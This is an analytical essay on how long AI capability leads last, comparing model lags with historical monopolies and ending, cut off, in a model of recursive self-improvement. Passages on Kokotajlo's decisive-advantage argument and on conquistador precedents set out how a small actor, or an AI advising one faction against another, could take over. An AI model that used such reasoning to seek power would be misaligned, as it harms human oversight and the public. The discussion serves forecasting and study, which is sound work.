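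### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models show how long a capability stays exclusive to the companies that sell access to it. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best closed one in the first five months of 2026, compared with an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

To calculate the lag, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. This rule favors the follower, because a model counts as having caught up even if it is probably a little worse. If the open-weight model must score higher, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. The leading closed model had last scored below that on 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini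 3 Pro came out, so the lag under the stricter rule was five months. The lag then grew by a day every day until a better open-weight model appeared.

The capability gap averaged 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. That is closer to the stricter figure.

Lags on individual skills vary. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on cyber attack skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, released by Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and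 further behind on the long ones. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed.

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was 6–7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber skills, near the top of AISI's newer range of four to seven months. The estimate appears in *Open-weight models*, a list of Epoch AI's findings, which also gives a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. On Artificial Analysis's general index, however, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026). Because these figures come from different tests, they can't show whether the gap grew between June and October.

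### What public tests miss

Followers may look closer to the leaders than they are because they concentrate on public benchmarks. The essay *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so an apparent four-month lag would be about seven or eight months. Private benchmarks may overstate the gap, though, because testers often rent Chinese open models from outside companies to keep the questions secret, and some of those companies may run the models badly.

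How Zhipu's GLM-5.3 compares with Anthropic's Mythos 5 depends heavily on the test. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, slightly above Mythos 5's 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which requires a model to turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. These are Zhipu's own figures, so it had little reason to make its model look worse on the second test.

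Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed a similar contrast. In July 2026 it came third on Artificial Analysis's index, and El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) said it practically matched Anthropic's most advanced model for a fraction of the cost. But when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on offensive cyber tasks, it was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had found much the same of GLM-5.2.

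The followers' models are capable outside tests too. One that is half a year behind can still be good enough for a particular job, or for a particular kind of harm. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* says that AI researchers were still using GLM-5.2 in their own work weeks after its release, partly because it was fast. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published but not yet distributed security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each.

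A bigger problem is that public scores cover only released models, and a company may keep a better one to itself for commercial or safety reasons. The measured gap is then too small if the leader is holding back a model and too large if the follower is.

### Chinese developers at the end of 2026

Estimates of China's position differ greatly depending on whether they use percentages or months. In July, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the performance gap had fallen to 6% in June, from an average of 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3% in October.

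Estimates in months show no such collapse. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, puts the lag at about six and a half months across dozens of tests. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, November 2026) reported that it could reach nine months as export controls and the campaign against distillation take effect.

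Both kinds of estimate can be correct, because percentage gaps shrink when tests become easy for everyone, even if the follower is no closer in time. The estimates in months are more useful for judging how long a lead lasts, and they put China roughly as far behind as it was on average over the previous three years. Qian similarly observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently found Chinese models behind, yet people keep describing China as catching up.

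The American lead over China seems to have grown recently. Ahmed reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index in November and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, whereas Fable 5 and Kimi K3 were only three points apart in July. But Artificial Analysis had just changed its mix of tests, which could explain much of the difference. It will take several more releases to tell whether the Chinese lag is really growing.

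The strongest follower also changes. Moonshot and Zhipu took turns as the strongest Chinese developer on Epoch AI's index in the first half of 2026, and DeepSeek had been the best known a year earlier. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts America's three frontier companies with a changing group of dozens in China. A leader has to stay ahead of whichever rival is strongest at the time, so its lead over the group is shorter than its average lead over any one member. If one Chinese company failed, another would probably take its place within months.

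### Three capabilities and how they spread

Averages don't show what happened to particular advances. GPT-3, the first reasoning models and the first AI to complete a difficult simulated cyber attack each gave one company a lead that people could date.

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. The paper gave its size, 175 billion weights, and outlined its design and training data, but OpenAI did not release the weights. The Chinese company Huawei and its partners announced a Chinese-language model of similar size 11 months later, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released an English one after 15 months. DeepMind published Gopher, which was larger than GPT-3 and beat it on most tests, after 19 months, but had trained it in November and December 2020. OpenAI's real lead over its closest rival was therefore only about seven months, though outsiders could not have known this at the time.

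Researchers without a large company behind them waited longer for a model like GPT-3. Meta began sharing the weights of OPT-175B, a deliberate copy of GPT-3, in May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper. Hardware failures had forced Meta's team to restart the training run at least 35 times in two months, a practical problem that a published paper does little to prevent. By the time Meta released the weights, OpenAI had moved on to GPT-3.5, so matching GPT-3 did not remove OpenAI's lead.

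The same thing happened faster with reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI previewed o1. Investors took it as a sign that China had caught up, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. But R1 did not overtake o1 on Epoch AI's index, and OpenAI had already announced a stronger successor, o3, in December 2024. No Chinese model passed o3 until January 2026, when Kimi K2.5 did so on Epoch AI's later scores, nine months after o3's release and 13 months after its announcement. The first reasoning model, o1, was therefore much easier to match than o3, perhaps because o3 depended more on compute and less on a single idea.

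*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) adds that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but a model can match a rival's test scores without replacing it in practice.

The third case is a simulated company network that AISI calls "The Last Ones". An AI agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic at first gave only to selected organisations, became the first model to finish it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second by May, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

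OpenAI could hardly have copied Anthropic in that time. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and training and testing such a model takes months, so the two companies must have been developing the same ability in parallel. This kind of lead is short because competitors use similar methods and amounts of compute, and better secrecy would not have lengthened it.

The test is a limited measure of a lead. Its dates are when AISI ran each model, and the developer may have had a model capable of finishing well before then. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that barely completes the 32 steps from one that could do something far harder. Because the network has no active defenders, finishing it does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

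Open-weight developers did not keep up with this jump. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Mythos Preview but typically stalled at around step 11. AISI warned that the lag of four to seven months it had measured against closed models from before April might not apply to newer closed models. The October estimate for GLM-5.3 puts it at roughly the level closed models had reached before Mythos Preview. The advantage lasted a few weeks over other developers in the leading group and at least several months over those outside it.

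### Who has led in AI coding tools?

A decisive lead would supposedly matter most in AI that writes code, where the leader has changed repeatedly. The company with the best model has often not had the most customers.

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, previewed its Copilot assistant in June 2021 and began charging for it a year later. The assistant suggested code as programmers typed, using Codex, an OpenAI model derived from GPT-3. Copilot had little serious competition at first, and by early 2024 it had 1.3 million paying subscribers.

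The lead in model quality shifted before the lead in customers did. Many programmers came to prefer Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. That October, Microsoft's GitHub added it to Copilot alongside OpenAI's models, so Microsoft could keep its customers without having the best model itself. Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers by January 2026. The startup behind the AI code editor Cursor also relied largely on other companies' models, and it passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in November 2025.

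Coding assistants then moved from suggesting code to doing whole tasks. In February 2025, Anthropic previewed Claude Code, an agent that can edit files, run tests and fix its own mistakes. Anthropic put Claude Code's annualised revenue at $1 billion by November and more than $2.5 billion the following February. OpenAI launched a competing agent in the spring of 2025, reusing the name Codex, and released a version of GPT-5 specialised for it in September. OpenAI, which had supplied the model behind the first successful coding assistant, now had to catch up with a product from a company founded by its former employees.

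By the summer of 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion. Cloutier and colleagues attribute its rapid growth to coding and similar work by agents, and judge that the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same tasks. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, GLM-5.2 topped one global ranking of coding agents in June. Yet 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, earns far less than Anthropic partly because anyone can run an open-weight model without paying its developer.

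Price differences are large enough to threaten the revenue lead. El Financiero describes a test in which Bloomberg Businessweek and the evaluation company Vals AI had seven models build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully. Building the site cost $48.99 with Claude Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3, $4.35 with OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. A small website is an easy job by current standards, so the test could not show whether Fable 5 was worth the extra money on harder jobs.

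Some customers have already switched to cheaper models. Polsia, a San Francisco startup that uses AI agents to run other companies' routine work, moved most of its work to a model from the Chinese developer MiniMax and cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem. He still seems to think Anthropic's models are better, but not by enough to justify paying $900,000 more a month for most of Polsia's tasks.

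## What happened to earlier technological leads?

Leads between AI developers have mostly lasted weeks or months, but in other technologies the first holder has sometimes stayed ahead for years. The atomic and hydrogen bombs offer evidence of how long a state can keep a weapon to itself. Secret methods for making and breaking codes most closely resemble an algorithmic lead. Lithography, which prints circuits onto chips, offers evidence of what keeps rivals out when the basic idea is public.

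| Lead | Holder and dates | Length | How it ended | What it won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945–1949 | 4 years | Soviet test | Use against Japan, few Soviet concessions |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952–1955 | 3 years | Soviet test | Nothing obvious |
| Public-key encryption | GCHQ, 1973–1977 | 3½ years | Independent rediscovery | Apparently nothing |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM and the NSA, 1974–1990 | At least 16 years | Independent rediscovery | A stronger American cipher |
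| Reading Enigma messages | Poland, then the Allies, 1932–1945 | 12 years, with gaps | Germany's defeat | Warning of German plans |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | ASML, since about 2018 | 8 years so far | It continues | A profitable monopoly |

### The atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949. Soviet spies shortened the American monopoly, though nobody knows exactly by how much. The historian David Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spying, according to Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995). Gordon Dean, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a recent estimate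 of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. On these figures, the monopoly would have lasted between four and a half and seven years without the spies.

All three estimates compare a known date with a guess. But they fit fairly well with the CIA's 1946 forecast that the Soviets might have a bomb between 1950 and 1953.

Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, and gave the Soviets a sketch of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions. In this design, ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough for a chain reaction. The sketch was especially useful because the Western allies had tried to buy up the world's best uranium ore. The Soviets could make plutonium from the poorer ore they had, but a simpler bomb using enriched uranium would have taken them longer and cost more. The stolen design therefore made the allies' control of ore less effective.

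Soviet physicists were also skilled enough to use what they received. A team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied Soviet papers from 1939 and 1940 and concluded that Soviet nuclear physics was as advanced as anyone's, according to Time. In 1940, two Soviet researchers, Flerov and Petrzhak, were the first to prove that uranium atoms sometimes split without an outside trigger.

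After the Cold War, former intelligence officers claimed most of the credit for the Soviet bomb. Khariton and Smirnov rejected this claim in *The Khariton version* (1993). Khariton had been the bomb's chief designer, so he had a reputation to defend, as the former officers did. In *History Today*'s more balanced account, the scientists admitted that the intelligence had helped them avoid unproductive approaches but left them many problems to solve.

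The Soviets built slowly at first because their leaders did not take the reports seriously enough. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected they were a trick to make the country waste money. After Hiroshima, Stalin told the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to ask for whatever he liked. The first Soviet test came four years later, whereas the American project had taken about three years from its formal start. The Soviets needed longer, even with stolen plans and proof that a bomb would work, because they still had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. The CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet programme.

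The United States won very few concessions from the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb. Holloway finds that Washington never worked out a clear strategy for using the bomb to get them, and that Stalin deliberately took a hard line over Berlin and Eastern Europe to show that it did not frighten him. Fuchs had also helped Stalin see how small the threat was. The Americans had only nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948.

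### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite a much more powerful fusion reaction. The United States never had this idea to itself. The Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel wrote to Kurchatov about the possibility in 1945, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root*. Making it work was much harder. On 31 January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession, President Truman ordered the American programme to continue (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

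The length of the American lead in hydrogen bombs depends on which Soviet test counts. In November 1952 the United States set off a two-stage device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. It weighed around 80 tons and needed a refrigeration plant, so no aircraft could carry it. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a much weaker bomb that used some fusion and could fit in an aircraft. The Soviets tested a true two-stage bomb in November 1955, three years after the Americans.

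Fuchs's spying can't explain much of this. He had attended a conference on the hydrogen bomb at Los Alamos and passed on an early design, but American scientists found the design that worked in 1951, when he was already in prison. Holloway concludes that Soviet scientists developed the weapon independently. The two bombs suggest that a rival's good scientists, large budget and reason to hurry mattered more than spying, but they don't show how a poorer or less determined rival would have done.

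### Secret algorithms

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that this was unnecessary in principle, but he couldn't find a practical method. His colleague Clifford Cocks heard about the problem in 1973 and solved it in an evening. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, multiplies them to get n, and publishes n. The sender turns the message into a number m and calculates:

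coded message = remainder when mⁿ is divided by n

Anyone can do this calculation, but undoing it requires the two primes. Multiplying the primes is easy, but if they are large enough, an ordinary computer is extremely slow at finding them from n.

GCHQ kept the method secret, but outsiders soon found it. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, began working on the same problem in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and in 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found a practical method, now called RSA. It works like Cocks's method, except that it replaces the exponent n with another published number. GCHQ therefore had the method to itself for about three and a half years. The agency seems to have gained nothing from it, because its computers were too slow for the calculations. It did not acknowledge the work publicly until 1997, when RSA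 was already protecting purchases on the web.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer. It attacks a cipher by encoding many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studying how the coded versions differ. IBM researchers found it in 1974 while designing a cipher for the American government, and learned that the National Security Agency (NSA) already knew about it. They strengthened the cipher against the attack and kept the method secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990, and IBM confirmed in 1994 that it had known about it since 1974.

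Both were mathematical ideas that needed little equipment, so cost probably doesn't explain why one was rediscovered in three and a half years and the other took at least 16. One likely reason is that several people were already looking for a way to share keys, while few outsiders in the 1970s studied attacks on modern ciphers. AI now has tens of thousands of researchers looking for better methods, which makes early rediscovery more likely.

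### Wartime codebreaking

Germany's armed forces encoded radio messages with the Enigma machine. Its rotors changed the letter substitutions after every keystroke, and operators changed the starting settings every day. Polish mathematicians first broke the military version in December 1932. They shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939, weeks before Germany invaded Poland.

At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman designed a machine called the bombe to speed up the work. Codebreakers guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as one used in weather reports. The bombe then ran through possible rotor positions and rejected those that contradicted the guess, and people checked the few that were left.

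The Allies protected the secret by limiting how they used the decoded messages. If a message revealed a supply ship's route, they might fly a reconnaissance plane within sight of the crew before attacking, so that the Germans would blame the plane. Germany never worked out that the Allies were reading its messages, and the British public did not learn the full story until 1974.

But the method stopped working whenever Germany changed its machines or procedures enough. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to its U-boat machines, and the Allies could not read those messages for ten months. German codebreakers, meanwhile, read a major British naval code for much of 1942 and 1943. The historian Harry Hinsley, who had worked at Bletchley, estimated that the intelligence shortened the war by two to four years. That estimate depends on how the war would otherwise have gone, but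 few other secret algorithms have had such an obvious use.

### Why rivals can't copy a lithography machine

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. It uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation of machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, although the idea has been public since at least 1986, when the Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first images made this way.

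Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. The first pulse flattens each droplet, and the second turns it into a hot gas that gives off the light. Air and ordinary lenses absorb this light, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors so smooth that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be less than a millimetre tall.

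A rival that stole all the drawings would still need somebody to make those mirrors. ASML depends on Zeiss for optics, the German company Trumpf for lasers, and Cymer, an American company it bought in 2013, for light sources. These suppliers spent years learning to meet its requirements. Their engineers have tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and find hard to write down, such as how to tell which of several thousand parts is causing a fault.

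The cost of developing EUV also kept rivals out. ASML says it spent more than €6 billion on it over 17 years. In 2012 its largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to pay €1.38 billion towards its research. A second company would have to spend a similar amount, then persuade those customers to trust an unproven machine in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon both built experimental EUV equipment but gave up.

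Export rules also protect the lead, since the Dutch government has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not made working chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. If they are right, China will have taken more than a decade to match machines that chipmakers began using for mass production in 2018 and 2019.

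Leads in running the factories are less secure. Intel had the most advanced process for years, then fell behind the Taiwanese company TSMC in the late 2010s after long delays with one new generation of the process. A few years earlier, Samsung had caught up with TSMC with help from Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher who had left TSMC. In 2023, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, used the older type of lithography to make phone chips for Huawei that resembled TSMC's chips from 2018.

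Even a leading company can struggle to transfer its skills to a new site. In 2023 TSMC delayed its first factory in Arizona by a year because it could not find enough experienced workers to install the equipment, and it sent technicians from Taiwan to help. TSMC already owned every relevant design and document, and these alone would have been much less useful to a rival without those technicians.

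AI developers have some of the protection that ASML has, because a large training run also depends on experience and expensive equipment. But the main chipmakers sell to several competing developers, whereas ASML's suppliers have built their most specialised products around one customer.

### How fast do ordinary industrial secrets leak?

Famous cases can be misleading, since most companies never hold anything like an atomic bomb or an EUV monopoly. The economist Edwin Mansfield studied more typical leads in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). He asked 100 American firms in 13 manufacturing industries how long rivals usually took to learn that the firm had decided to develop a major new product or process, and how long they took to learn in detail how the finished product or process worked.

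The firms said rivals generally knew about a development decision within 12 to 18 months, and about the details of a new product or process within about a year. If a product takes three years to develop, competitors will often hear about it before the work is half finished. Mansfield found the information travelled through departing staff, suppliers, customers, conferences, patents and reverse engineering.

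These answers are the firms' own impressions, and a firm may not notice every leak. Copying a product also takes time and money after a rival learns how it works. In 1981 Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products and found that, on average, imitating one cost about 65% as much as developing it and took about 70% as long. A rival would thus need about two years, from the time it started, to copy a product that took three years to develop.

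*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study, used citations to measure how long companies took to build on one another's work. The most common delay was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are longer than Mansfield's partly because a company has to learn of an idea, use it and publish something before it can cite it. Ideas seem to spread faster in AI by every measure, judging by how soon DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model. Software also needs no new production line, so the 70% figure may be too high for a model that a rival can train on chips it already has.

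### Ding's case for broad adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that being first matters less than most accounts suggest. He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which can improve work in many industries. In his view, the country that spreads such a technology furthest through its economy gains the most, wherever the technology was invented.

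Ding's best example is the rivalry between Germany and the United States before the First World War. Germany led in chemical research and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States was behind in chemicals but used machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, from guns and sewing machines to bicycles and cars. It became the leading economic power, and Ding attributes this partly to its ability to train large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. He makes a similar argument about Japan, which led in some kinds of electronics in the 1980s but did not spread computers through its economy as widely as the United States did.

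If the same is true of AI, a company that hides its best coding model gives up much of the economic benefit, and a country with many competent users could gain more than the country with the best laboratory. But the evidence comes from a few countries over several decades, and many other things affected their growth. Ding's theory is also about economic power, so it may not apply to weapons. An atomic bomb could destroy a city even if only a few people knew how to use it, and a secret AI tool for attacking computer networks might also need only a few users.

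### Kokotajlo's argument and the mistake in it

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo argues that one AI project could get decisively ahead even if progress is gradual and many projects share in it. His evidence for the premise that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world is mainly about weapons. Steamships with iron hulls, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. But navies copied each other quickly. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad in 1859, and Britain launched its own a year later. Germany had an equivalent of the British battleship Dreadnought by 1909, three years after it entered service. Kokotajlo accepts that no power got 30 years ahead in this period, so he has to explain why an AI project might do better.

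In Kokotajlo's model, every project makes discoveries and chooses which ones to publish. Each project can use all public discoveries plus those it has kept private. The project with the most private discoveries therefore knows more than any other, even if the rest of the world makes most of the discoveries. Kokotajlo expects leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because leaks and spying still depend on people and institutions. He also thinks investors or a government could support a secretive project for about five years.

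Kokotajlo contrasts this with Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery secret. British law banned skilled workers from emigrating, but Samuel Slater left anyway in 1789 and rebuilt the spinning machines in Rhode Island, largely from memory. Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks much more than a single AI project would.

Critics objected that a company earns less if it refuses to sell its inventions, so it may fall behind competitors that can afford more chips. They also argued that an army sent back 30 years in time might run out of fuel and ammunition, because the older economy could not make enough of what the army needed. The AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but doubted that a company could.

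Kokotajlo later found a problem that he thought none of the critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA stands for "decisive strategic advantage"), he wrote that his original argument was wrong because he had confused the number of discoveries a leader keeps secret with the time a follower needs to catch up. This is close to the difference between a capability gap and a calendar lead.

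Suppose every project gains access to ten new ideas a year, and the leader has 30 ideas that the follower lacks, which puts it three years ahead. Now suppose AI makes research ten times as fast. The leader gains 100 ideas a year, 90 of them public and ten its own, while the follower gains the same 90 and eight of its own. After three years the leader's advantage has grown from 30 ideas to 36. But the follower now gains 98 ideas a year, so even without stealing any, it can cover 36 in about four and a half months, and the leader's three-year lead has shrunk to that.

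Kokotajlo had argued that faster progress would reduce the lead needed for domination from 30 years to three. That may still be true, but faster research also shortens the lead that a project already has. In this example, 30 years at the old speed and three years at the new speed both equal 300 ideas, and the leader is only 36 ahead.

If every project kept all its ideas secret, the lead in time would stay the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars speeding up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. When most ideas are public, the gap in time shrinks, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. A project can avoid this only if it makes a large share of the world's relevant discoveries itself. Kokotajlo guesses that 30% at the start of a period of rapid progress would probably be enough.

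He still believes that a 30-year lead could once have been decisive and that leads of four months to three years are fairly common today. But he told a commenter that correcting the mistake brought him close to the opposite conclusion, at least when many projects share the progress. The correction does not apply to a project that makes a sudden large discovery of its own, or whose AI speeds up only its own research.

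### Cortés and Pizarro

The other historical argument is that a small group can defeat a much larger power without being far ahead in technology. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group KatjaGrace ran on Bostrom's book, one participant offered the Spanish conquests in America as an example of a decisive advantage. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) developed the idea.

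Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, captured its emperor and took control of the capital, though fighting continued for decades. Kokotajlo also cites Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. Albuquerque's enemies also had gunpowder and, in several battles, more cannons.

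Kokotajlo attributes the invaders' success to a combination of somewhat better technology and better strategy and diplomacy. They had experience of conquest and knew how to turn local groups against one another. He suggests that an AI might likewise win by advising one human faction against another.

Several participants in the 2014 discussion doubted that a few hundred men had defeated millions. By the final attack on the Aztec capital, Cortés had roughly 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local allies. Smallpox had also killed many of the defenders and their leaders, and the Incas were suffering from an epidemic and a civil war. Kokotajlo at first limited his claim to times of chaos, but withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. The Portuguese victories under Albuquerque are his best evidence for withdrawing it, since neither disease nor civil war explains them.

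Kokotajlo denies that he picked only the successes. He says he guessed that a third example must exist and then found Albuquerque, and that the conquerors did not have many failures. But some of their failures were important. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés defeated in Mexico, later led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Albuquerque failed to take Aden in 1513, so Portugal never fully closed the Red Sea route to its competitors. The conquests are good evidence that a small force can sometimes take over a large state by winning allies, but not of how often this works. These invaders also drew on an entire continent's experience of war and shipbuilding.

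### What makes a lead last?

Leads have lasted longest when rivals needed more than the idea to catch up, or did not know they had a reason to respond. A competitor of ASML needs suppliers, skilled staff and years of practice. Germany had good codebreakers but did not know that Enigma had been broken. The American atomic monopoly was shorter because the Soviet Union already had the scientists and was willing to pay for the factories. GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography was short because several outsiders wanted to solve the same problem. Leads also last longer when the leader keeps improving, as ASML has, instead of relying on one discovery.

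A new AI algorithm would probably most resemble public-key encryption, because many people are looking for better methods and can test at least some of them cheaply. The lead could last longer if the company used the algorithm only internally, or if it worked only with data and chips that no rival could get. Neither condition would secure the lead, since staff can leave and rivals can build larger data centres.

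Such comparisons can disprove sweeping claims, such as that every secret algorithm leaks within a few years, but they can't establish how often a large lead becomes decisive. None of the six leads in the table gave its holder control of the world. Even in a random sample, six failures in a row would have a 5% chance if the true success rate were 39%. This sample isn't random, because historians write about leads that mattered, people forget the ones that ended quickly, and some secret methods may never have become public. Mansfield's survey has less of this selection bias because he started with firms instead of famous inventions, but it covers ordinary industrial products, where a decisive lead was never likely.

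## Could AI that writes AI code make a short lead permanent?

A coding model can help its developer build a better model. If AI does much of the research, a developer that is a few months ahead may also work faster than its rivals, so its lead could grow instead of fading. Many people call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. The laboratories' own figures suggest that the loop exists and is getting stronger. In a rough calculation from September 2026, the loop is too weak to keep progress accelerating by itself, but changing a few assumptions would reverse that result.

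### The case for compounding

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as a ratio:

rate of improvement = effort spent on improving the AI / difficulty of improving it

At first, people do all the work of improving AI. Once AI does most of it, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and progress speeds up unless further improvements get harder just as fast. Bostrom thought that if AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, two independent projects would be unlikely to make that transition at the same time. If it took decades, several probably would. If it took months or years, he thought either outcome was possible.

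*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes this happening at a fictional American company. Its AI first speeds up algorithmic progress to 1.5 times the normal rate, then to about 4 times in March 2027 and about 50 times by that autumn. A Chinese rival is around two months behind. But at 50 times the normal rate, two months of work produces about eight years of ordinary progress, so the American company's leaders can believe that a small lead matters a great deal.

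Amodei has made a milder version of the argument, writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help make smarter AI (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

### When does research speed itself up?

Economists use a simple model of research to work out when such a loop accelerates. In slightly different notation from Whitfill and Wu's, it is:

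growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^b

A is algorithmic efficiency, R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the gain is smaller because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

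If the same number of people do all the research, growth slows down as A rises. Now suppose that AI can do all of it on a fixed number of chips. Doubling efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in step with A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ − b). What matters is the returns to research effort:

r = λ / b

In the long run, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer, so progress continues but slows. Whitfill and Wu cite earlier work by Erdil and colleagues, which found that r could be above 1, though the evidence from different kinds of software was mixed.

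Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one. But if r is 0.8, a company whose AI does all its research would still see progress slow unless it bought more chips.

### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose that efficiency first takes 12 months to double and that each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The doublings take 12 months, 8.4, 5.9, 4.1 and so on. The total is:

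12 / (1 − 0.7) = 40 months

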